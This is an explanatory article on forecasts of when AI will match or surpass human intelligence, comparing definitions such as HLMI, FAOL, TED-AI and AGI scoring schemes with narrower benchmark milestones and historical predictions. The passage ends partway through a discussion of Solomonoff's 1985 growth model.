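# Forecasts of when AI will surpass human intelligence, compared with forecasts of narrower milestones

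## What these forecasts are about

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) give dates for things computers cannot yet do. Some concern a narrow milestone, which is a single task, test or score that AI either has or has not reached. Others concern a broad threshold, which is a level of general ability at which AI matches or surpasses humans across most or all tasks. Researchers have published dates for broad thresholds since the 1950s. Company heads, professional forecasters and volunteers on forecasting websites now publish them too.

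AI forecasts range from narrow questions, such as "When will AI solve CAPTCHAs?", to broad ones, such as "When will AI be smarter than humans?" A CAPTCHA is an automatic test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, such as a grid of photos in which a website visitor has to click every traffic light. Someone can settle the CAPTCHA question by picking a version of the test, running a program on it and counting the successes. Researchers at ETH Zurich did this in 2024 and reached 100% on Google's image challenges, according to United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI*. People can still disagree about which CAPTCHA counts and how high the success rate must be, but a forecaster can specify both beforehand in a sentence or two. These written rules for deciding whether and when the event has happened are called resolution criteria.

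People can check whether a program has solved a CAPTCHA without convening a panel of experts, but they have no procedure for measuring whether AI is "smarter than humans", because the phrase leaves open which abilities and which humans to compare. Microsoft and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran into this problem in a contract. Some of Microsoft's rights depend on whether OpenAI has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform ...". Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that the two companies agreed in October 2025 that a panel of experts would have to verify any announcement of AGI.

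Forecasts without such rules often have to be restated more precisely before anyone can check them. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate that prediction to make it checkable, and gave the restated version about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic could fairly reply that the restated version is not what it meant.

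### A forecast is a distribution, not a year

A full forecast is a probability distribution over dates. For each date, it gives the chance that the event will have happened by then. The lower quartile, median and upper quartile are the dates at which that chance reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, so half of the probability lies between the two quartiles. The 25% beyond the upper quartile covers all later dates and the possibility that the event never happens.

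Suppose that two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, both tell a journalist "2032". Their full forecasts, counted to the end of each year, look like this:

| | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2028 | 2032 | 2050 |
| Ben | 2031 | 2032 | 2034 |

The journalist reports the same year for Ana and Ben, but their forecasts differ in nearly every other way. Ana gives the event a 25% chance of happening by the end of 2028, which is plenty of reason to prepare now, while Ben gives it a much lower chance. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2034, Ben should rethink his forecast, because he gave it a 75% chance of happening by then. Ana would have less to explain, since she gave it between 50% and 75%.

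Real distributions tend to be lopsided like Ana's, because the event can't happen before today but could happen arbitrarily far in the future. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median for "the first general AI system" was November 2030 in late October 2026, with quartiles at March 2028 and October 2036. The upper quartile is almost six years after the median, and the lower one is less than three years before it. A year earlier, the median for the same question, which Barnett (2020) posed as *When will the first general AI system be devised*, was October 2033. The median moved about three years in twelve months, but the old median is still well within the new quartiles. The median for Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI barely moved over the same period, from August to September 2027.

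In a group forecast, "median" can mean either one person's median date or the middle one of everyone's median dates, which is usually the group's headline figure. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They asked each respondent how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of an event, then fitted a gamma distribution (a curve with a long tail to the right) to the three answers. One event was a single broadly capable system that could do 99% of the tasks people are paid for. The middle answer for a 50% chance was 50 years. The mean was 106 years, since a few very distant answers can raise a mean a lot. Fifteen of the 164 people who completed the survey gave at least one answer so distant that the team interpreted it as "never".

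### Who makes them

The largest group of forecasters is researchers who publish at AI conferences and answer a questionnaire, usually once. The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the policy institute RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), gives 2047 as the latest survey median for high-level machine intelligence, roughly machines that outdo humans at every task. The AI Impacts surveys also cover narrow milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes one that covered 32 of them and asked for the dates by which each had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached.

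Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus let anyone post a probability and revise it as news comes in. About 1,900 people have forecast on Metaculus's general AI question. Superforecasters are people whom organisers chose for their accurate forecasts in past tournaments. Those forecasts were mostly on questions with much shorter horizons than these.

Modellers calculate dates from assumptions about trends in computing power or in the length of task that AI can finish. These dates can change quickly. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The term means AI that a leading AI company would keep for coding even if that meant losing its human software engineers. According to a review by Sarma and colleagues, the central estimates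 from both computing-power models and prediction markets fall in the 2030s, well before those of surveyed researchers. Differences in definition explain part of that gap, but the review finds that people with similar training and the same data still disagree even when they use the same definition.

Company heads get the most press and usually give only a year. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human" around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that Musk simply pushed back the date, but the threshold changed as well. The newer forecast leaves out physical work and no longer mentions "any one human". Without resolution criteria, it is hard to say whether Musk has become more or less cautious.

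Headlines can also differ from the forecasts they report. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* draws on a 2025 interview with Altman, the head of OpenAI. He said he would be "very surprised" if 2030 came without "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". That implies much better than even odds, so 2030 is not his median. And a machine can do things that people cannot, as a pocket calculator does, without surpassing human intelligence. By July 2026, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), Altman had announced that the singularity, a term with no agreed test, was already here.

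### Benchmarks, saturation and uneven ability

Many narrow milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems, marked in a fixed way, used to compare AI models. Once the best models all score close to the maximum, the remaining differences are mostly noise, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish between them. Sarma and colleagues write that this problem, called saturation, often sets in within two years of a leading benchmark's release.

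Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the gap's standard error, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance alone. If the result is $R$, the saturation index is $\exp(-R^2)$. It ranges from 0, when the models are clearly different, to 1, when they are indistinguishable.

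Their formula would treat a hypothetical benchmark of 10,000 questions as if it had 100, so that very large tests do not look misleadingly precise. If the best model scored 95% and the fifth-best 94%, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, $R$ would be about 0.31 and the index would be about 0.91, in their top band. With scores of 60% and 40%, the index would fall to about 0.0002. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks they examined showed saturation, and older benchmarks showed it more often.

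The formula doesn't include a human score. Models can score above the human level on a benchmark and still be spread out enough for the benchmark to distinguish between them. They can also cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. "Saturated" and "human-level" are therefore different claims, though news reports tend to conflate them.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of small turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. At the launch in March 2026, humans scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carries forward only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features switched on. A forecast in March of when AI would pass 90% would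 therefore have needed to specify the setup. ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Unlike much of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

The reason for that caution is that AI's abilities are uneven. A person who can do research mathematics can almost certainly count the mugs on a table, so among people the hard skill is good evidence of the easy one. With AI this inference often fails. Researchers call this "jagged intelligence". Bhatia (2026) describes it in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* as a jagged boundary between what AI can and cannot do.

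*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on November 24, 2026, tests models on 544 elementary questions, many with pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photo have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated runs and close variants of the same question. The best of them scored 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Models of this class have also contributed to computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow.

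Kelly and colleagues looked for weak spots by keeping a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, so the exam does not measure how often AI fails at easy things in general. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Still, these weaknesses exist in models that do mathematics too hard for almost everyone who could pass the exam.

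### Early predictions

Some of the founders of AI thought that anyone who understood great chess playing would also understand human thought. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. He also said that machines would handle the whole range of problems open to the human mind in a "visible future", but gave no date. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. Deep Blue could do little else, and according to Scientific American, chess "suddenly became less important in the intelligence discussion".

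Simon's more famous forecast, made in 1960, was that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". They were still not capable of this in 1980 or for long afterwards. But Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that the original passage is less sweeping than the quotation suggests. In it, Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

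Marvin Minsky said in 1961, when he was 33, that machines might surpass us in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved", which was wrong on any ordinary reading of "generation". The most quoted prediction is from 1970, when *Life* magazine quoted him as predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. It is also the least reliable, because Minsky denied having said it and the article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

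Muehlhauser reads the histories as showing that most researchers had seen how hard the problem was by the mid-1970s. Methods that worked on carefully simplified problems failed on larger ones. Money and excitement returned in the early 1980s, this time for expert systems, which were programs for one specialised job. One of these, R1, configured customers' computer orders and was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. R1 succeeded at its job, but it did not bring researchers closer to a machine that could do any work a man can do.

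Specialists as a group were more cautious than their spokesmen. Donald Michie published the results of a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. According to Muehlhauser, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. Apparently no one asked them how confident they were, so the poll shows how their opinions varied but not how likely any of them thought each time range was.

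The respondents who answered 20 years had been proved wrong by 1992. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that almost three quarters of the respondents had still not been refuted. The 50-year mark passed in 2022. Few people would say that year's systems were as intelligent as an adult human, although the poll included no test that could settle it. If they were not, the largest and most pessimistic group of respondents was right.

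## How forecasters define AI that surpasses an individual human

Donald Michie left his respondents to decide what would count as adult human intelligence in a computer, but later surveyors put a definition in the question. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, which reports a poll of about 550 experts in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They defined it by behaviour because experts disagree about what intelligence is, and they wanted a new term because existing ones, such as "artificial general intelligence", were associated with particular camps.

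Parts of this definition were still unclear. One expert replied that they couldn't say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most", since it could refer to most of the professions on a list or to the professions that most working people have.

### What a definition has to settle

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI framework, from 2023, compares AI with percentiles of skilled adults rather than with the typical human. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that a "Competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The framework grades narrow systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces its examples, which rate Deep Blue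 as a narrow Virtuoso and Apple's assistant Siri as narrow and Competent. The best general systems of 2024 had reached only the bottom level, "Emerging". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to sorting systems into just narrow and general, because a system can be more or less general, and they propose five levels of generality instead.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt defined a stricter standard in 2024, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues note that these tasks include adapting to new situations and learning new skills.

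The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others, uses the most detailed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

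Definitions that go through occupations one by one compare the AI with a different human each time, so "smarter than a person" is a much stricter standard than it sounds. A lawyer at the 90th percentile of lawyers is usually very poor at radiology. An AI that beat the 90th percentile in every desk job would have a wider range of skills than anyone who has ever lived.

The share of tasks that a definition requires machines to do can matter even more than the person it compares them with. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 and redefined HLMI as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Because this definition says "every" instead of "most", HLMI would not have arrived if machines fell short on a single task, such as tuning pianos.

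Grace and colleagues pointed out that their definition was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, but they kept the same name, and people have confused the two since. Sarma and colleagues use the "every task" definition in their summary and "most human professions" in their chapter on definitions. Later they apply the "most human professions" definition to results from the AI Impacts surveys, which used the "every task" one.

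Grace and colleagues instead asked some respondents about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents put FAOL decades later than HLMI, although Grace and colleagues call the two questions "logically similar" and machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation.

Both definitions from the 2016 survey include physical work such as surgery and plumbing. TED-AI and the panel's AGI leave it out, so either could arrive while building sites, kitchens and hospital wards still depended on people. The definitions also set different cost limits. A system that uses $400 of computing to do a job for which a person charges $100 would meet the panel's limit but be too expensive to meet Grace and colleagues' definition.

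The definitions also differ in how many systems may share the work. Müller and Bostrom describe one machine that can do most professions. FAOL allows a different machine for each occupation, so a collection of specialised programs and robots could satisfy it without anything resembling general intelligence. On that reading, FAOL is reached when the last of many narrow milestones is met.

Finally, a definition may require that the AI exists, that customers can buy it, or that people use it. The table compares the main definitions on all these points.

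| Definition | Compared with | Share of tasks | Physical work counts? | Limit on cost | One system or many | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (2012–13 poll) | Typical human | Most professions | Yes | None | One | It exists |
| HLMI (2016 survey) | Human workers | Every task | Yes | Below human cost | Many allowed | It exists |
| FAOL (2016 survey) | Human workers | Every occupation | Yes | Below human cost | Many allowed | Someone could build it |
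| AGI in OpenAI's charter (2018) | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Not stated | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Competent AGI in Google DeepMind's Levels (2023) | Median skilled adult | Most tasks | Not required | None | One | It exists |
| TED-AI (2024) | Best human experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No | None | Not stated | It exists |
| AGI in the expert panel's survey (2026) | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every desk occupation | No | Five times human cost | One | It is on sale |

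Even the panel's wording is open to dispute. In a footnote to the same article, the Forecasting Research Institute describes the event as AI outperforming "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". The best person in a profession is usually much better than someone at the 90th percentile. The panelists also forecast the event only indirectly, by giving the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it did. The institute leaves the final decision to a group of people, as Microsoft and OpenAI do with their panel of experts.

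### Scoring ten mental abilities

Some researchers define AGI by mental abilities rather than jobs. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". The comparison is explicitly with one such adult, not with the combined skills of all well-educated people.

Their list of abilities comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built it by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, gave each 10% of the total and divided those points among narrower abilities with sample questions. They count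 a system that scores 100% as an AGI.

| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
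| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The retrieval score, for example, has two parts. Producing ideas and words quickly is worth up to 6%, and both models got 4%. The other 4% is for not making things up, and both got 0%. One sample question for memory storage asks the system to recall an address that the user mentioned earlier that day. Users can partly get around weak memory storage by pasting old conversations into the model's input, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and say they break down over days or weeks.

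The definition has no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time, so the definition should take longer to go out of date than an ordinary benchmark. Grading by hand also means that two graders can disagree about the same system.

Scores for newer models are hard to find. In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a November paper, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), still used the 2025 figures. Newer models would certainly do better on some of the abilities. The October benchmark *DyadMem* (2026) tested 20 models on remembering their past work with a user. When given the right memories, the models answered between 79% and 96% of the questions correctly. When they had to record, update and find the memories themselves, the four proprietary models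 averaged 57%, and the best model overall, Kimi-K3, scored 75%.

It would be odd to give Kimi-K3 a zero for memory storage after that result, but Hendrycks and colleagues might count a searchable store of notes as another contortion. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Google DeepMind's Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and outsiders can't separate them. They admit that this is awkward, like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Including tools can change scores considerably, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its memory features.

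### Objections to equal weights

Weighting the ten abilities equally gives some individual tasks strange weights. Planning a two-week trip around flight times and a friend's schedule counts for 1% of the total, the same as drawing as many circles as possible with a computer mouse in 20 seconds. Hendrycks and colleagues chose their weights to reward breadth and describe them as one reasonable choice among many.

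They also left out six physical or sensory abilities from their starting list of 16, because they wanted to measure the mind and not its sensors or limbs. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but proposes a score that gives half the weight to sensing and movement. An AI with perfect marks for thinking and no body would get 50% on that scale, though it would count as an AGI on the 2025 scale.

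The deeper objection is to averaging at all. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that an average lets strength in one ability make up for total failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this. They compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati prefers to change the formula, and replaces the ordinary average of the scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ with a generalised mean:

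$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 1$, this is the ordinary average. As $p$ gets smaller, low scores reduce the result more. If a system scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, the ordinary average is 50, the geometric mean (the limit as $p$ approaches 0) is 30, and the harmonic mean ($p = -1$) is 18. A system that scores 50 on both abilities gets 50 on all three measures.

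Fourati averages the results over all values of $p$ from −1 to 1. GPT-4's score drops from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's drops from 58% to 24%. The 58% is Fourati's ordinary average, which is one point higher than the total above.

The exact figures depend on how zeros are handled, because a single zero would make the geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. With a number a hundred times smaller, it would be about 10%. Still, a narrow milestone adds more to general ability if it fixes one of the system's worst weaknesses than if it extends a strength. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30 out of 100, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16% to about 55%.

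In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, who helped write the definition, and Hiscott (2025) examine the weaknesses one at a time to predict when the original score will approach 100%. They expected ordinary engineering to solve the problems with vision, hearing, speed and made-up facts. On one test of spatial reasoning, for example, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in a little over a year, against a human average of 88.9%. They thought only lasting memory would need a breakthrough, about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Vision was still a problem in November 2026, when it accounted for most of the wrong answers on *Humanity's First Exam*.

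Burnell and colleagues propose ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows), and don't weight them. They would give the same tests to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows the percentage of the sample that the AI beats on each faculty. They say a system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

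Very few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one person in a thousand would be ($0.5^{10}$). They are related, so the true share is larger, but it must be well under half. Burnell and colleagues are still building their tests because they found large gaps in the existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

### One system, several verdicts

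Suppose a company sells an AI system called Tern. Tern proves theorems and writes software better than almost any specialist. It does other desk work about as well as the median professional, unless the job depends on remembering earlier work, because it retains almost nothing between sessions. The robots it controls tend to drop things. Tern costs a tenth of a human wage.

Tern fails the 2016 definition of HLMI because it can't do every task. It isn't TED-AI either, because the best experts beat it at most desk work, and TED-AI's tasks also include learning new skills. Tern meets the expert panel's conditions on price and availability, and its clumsy robots don't count against it. But it fails the panel's definition because it reaches only the 50th percentile in most desk occupations and would have to beat the 90th in all of them. FAOL is harder to judge because it concerns what someone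 could build, and another company might be able to build a better robot.

Whether Tern meets Müller and Bostrom's definition depends on how one counts "professions", the word they regretted using, because Tern matches the typical human in many office professions but hardly any manual ones. OpenAI's charter is just as open to interpretation. Tern matches people at a lot of economically valuable work but outperforms them mainly at mathematics and code, unless equal quality at a tenth of the price counts as outperforming. Google DeepMind's framework is the most favourable to Tern. It doesn't require physical ability, so Tern could reasonably count as Competent AGI, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) describes as the level that matches most earlier ideas of AGI. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, Tern would not be an AGI, because it scores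 zero on memory storage and so could score at most 90% overall.

Suppose the company makes Tern twice as good at mathematics. Tern would reach more narrow milestones, but none of these verdicts would change. If the company gave it a lasting memory instead, it could reach 100% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues and would have a much better case under Müller and Bostrom's definition. It would still need capable hands to count as HLMI in the 2016 sense.

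Aguilera Briones did something similar with real systems. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he tested the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance, and failed under those based on a psychological profile, learning efficiency or a scale of levels. He couldn't settle it under economic definitions, because nobody had shown that AI was replacing enough labour. He did all the scoring himself, so another reader might grade some definitions differently.

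### Capability, deployment and societal change

Forecasters disagree partly because they are predicting dates for different stages of AI development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability begins when a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that made it. Deployment begins when people build it into widely used products and everyday work. Societal change begins when it has measurable effects on things like productivity, jobs or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

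The gaps between the stages can be long. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may spread faster because companies can deliver software over the internet. ChatGPT, for example, reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI could help with its own deployment. But a company might keep such a system to itself for legal or strategic reasons.

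Most of the definitions in the table concern capability. The expert panel's definition also requires the system to be on sale, though nobody has to buy it. Sarma and colleagues write that full automation of labor (FAOL) "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the wording of Grace and colleagues doesn't require deployment. All occupations could be fully automatable by their definition while everyone still had a job. Some respondents may have misread the question as Sarma and colleagues did, which would help to explain their later dates.

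Which stage of AI development matters depends on the decision. A model that could help to design a dangerous virus is a safety problem before anyone sells it, whereas a ministry of labour can wait for signs that AI is affecting the job market. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

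### Do the goalposts move?

People who think AI has already reached human level often accuse doubters of moving the goalposts. In Scientific American, a friend of the writer says most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike, or even superhuman. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine does something that used to seem uniquely human. The Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, was the best-known standard for decades. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 clearly passed it in 2025, but the news attracted little attention.

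Some of the history supports the accusation that definitions of human-level AI have shifted. Müller and Bostrom describe an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, whose organisers assumed that the Turing test captured all of human intelligent behaviour. The respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would pass the test by 2040 and do Nobel-quality research by 2045, so they expected the two to arrive close together. The meaning of "AGI" has also changed. According to Burnell and colleagues, the book that popularised the term in 2007 described systems with some self-understanding and self-control that could "solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts" and learn to solve new ones. Today's best models arguably fit most of that description.

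The usual reply is that the early tests were poor proxies for general intelligence, since Deep Blue won at chess without the general intelligence that good human players had. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet made a broader argument, summarised in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), that benchmarks measure skill, and that with enough training data developers can give a system skill without any general ability to reason.

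Müller and Bostrom wrote that a machine with HLMI could very likely pass the Turing test, but they did not claim that a machine that passed the test would have HLMI. Someone who held that view in 2013 could consistently deny that HLMI had arrived when GPT-4.5 passed the test.

The definitions in the table don't seem to have become stricter as AI improved. The most demanding one, which requires AI to do every task at a lower cost than human labour, dates from 2016, when no machine was close to meeting even the weaker version from 2012. The panel's 2026 definition sets a higher standard in its choice of human, but it is easier to meet in other ways because it excludes physical work, ignores a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and allows the AI to cost five times as much as a person. The accusation that forecasters move the goalposts by making their definitions stricter therefore fits popular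 tests and loose descriptions of AGI much better than it fits the definitions in the surveys.

It is harder to judge whether a system is AGI when it quickly does well on a new test. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described the test's games as making the same demands as real-world tasks, such as novelty, ambiguity and planning. Months later, GPT-6 Astra did very well on them, but ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research firm Forrester concluded from the same scores that Astra was AGI, although it only just passed two of the firm's three criteria. ARC Prize can point out that in 2019 its co-founder, Chollet, defined intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills, and that only the tests have changed since. That is a good defence against the charge that ARC Prize changed its standard, but it also means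 that no score on ARC-AGI-3 would have been enough for it to call a system AGI.

Aguilera Briones thinks readers should ask who is allowed to change a definition and what they stand to gain. A company that profits from announcing AGI may still have a good definition, but it shouldn't be the only judge. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject that kind of standard because the iPhone has made billions of dollars without being generally intelligent.

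## How forecasters define AI that surpasses humanity as a whole

The definitions above compare AI with one person at a time. Even the expert panel's AGI only has to beat individual professionals. Some forecasters give dates for AI that is smarter than all humans combined, a phrase that could mean at least three different things.

AI that surpasses humanity as a whole could mean AI that does more thinking in a year than all people together. It could also mean AI that gets better results than the best human organisation on any problem, and so would design a better airliner than Airbus and a better vaccine than any drug company. Or it could mean only that AI is better than the best individual at everything, which is slightly stricter than TED-AI.

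A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, as three hypothetical AI systems illustrate. Clerks is a billion copies of an average office worker, running day and night at ten times human speed. Polymath is a single copy that works at human speed and beats the best person at every task. Institute can work on only one problem at a time, but beats any human organisation at that problem.

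| | More total work than all people | Better than the best organisation | Better than the best individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Yes | No | No |
| Polymath | No | No | Yes |
| Institute | No | Yes | Yes |

Clerks would do as much work as 30 billion people, but its billion average office workers might never find a proof that needs a great mathematician. Polymath would be a better engineer than anyone at Airbus, but designing an airliner takes thousands of years of work, which it would have to do alone. Institute would also outperform the best individual, because an organisation can give any problem to its best member. But its total output would be small compared with humanity's, because people work on millions of other problems at the same time.

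### From one clever man to a community of scientists

The idea of superintelligence is usually traced to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This definition compares the machine with the best individual, but Good extended the comparison to humanity as a whole. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

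The weak point in this argument is that designing a modern computer takes thousands of engineers, who use factories that other people built. A machine like Polymath could be better than each of them and still need a very long time to design its successor. Good could answer that people would make many copies of the machine and connect them. Good (1962) had already argued that several machines in close enough communication could just as well be called one, since their number would be "a matter of definition". For computers, then, the difference between an individual and an organisation may not matter much.

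Good also gave dates. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1959 report in which he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range of about 1972 to 1989. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century, but nobody did.

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, compared machines with a group of people instead in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985). His Milestone E is a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability in the fields it was designed for, Milestone F has "a capacity near that of the computer science community", and Milestone G has many times that capacity. The group is a single profession, which he modelled as 10,000 people. Later in the essay he writes of the "scientific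 community", which is much larger, without changing his calculations.

Those sums show how he got from F to G. Let $c$ be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and let $R$ be yearly spending on AI scientists. If $R = 1$, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Then

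$$\frac{dc}{dt} = Rx, \qquad \frac{d\ln x}{dt} = Ac.$$

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy machines. The second means that computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of computer scientists. Solomonoff set $A = (\ln 2)/4$, so that the human community alone would double $x$ every four years, which was roughly the trend of his time. Together, the equations give

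$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{A(c^2-1)}{2} + R.$$

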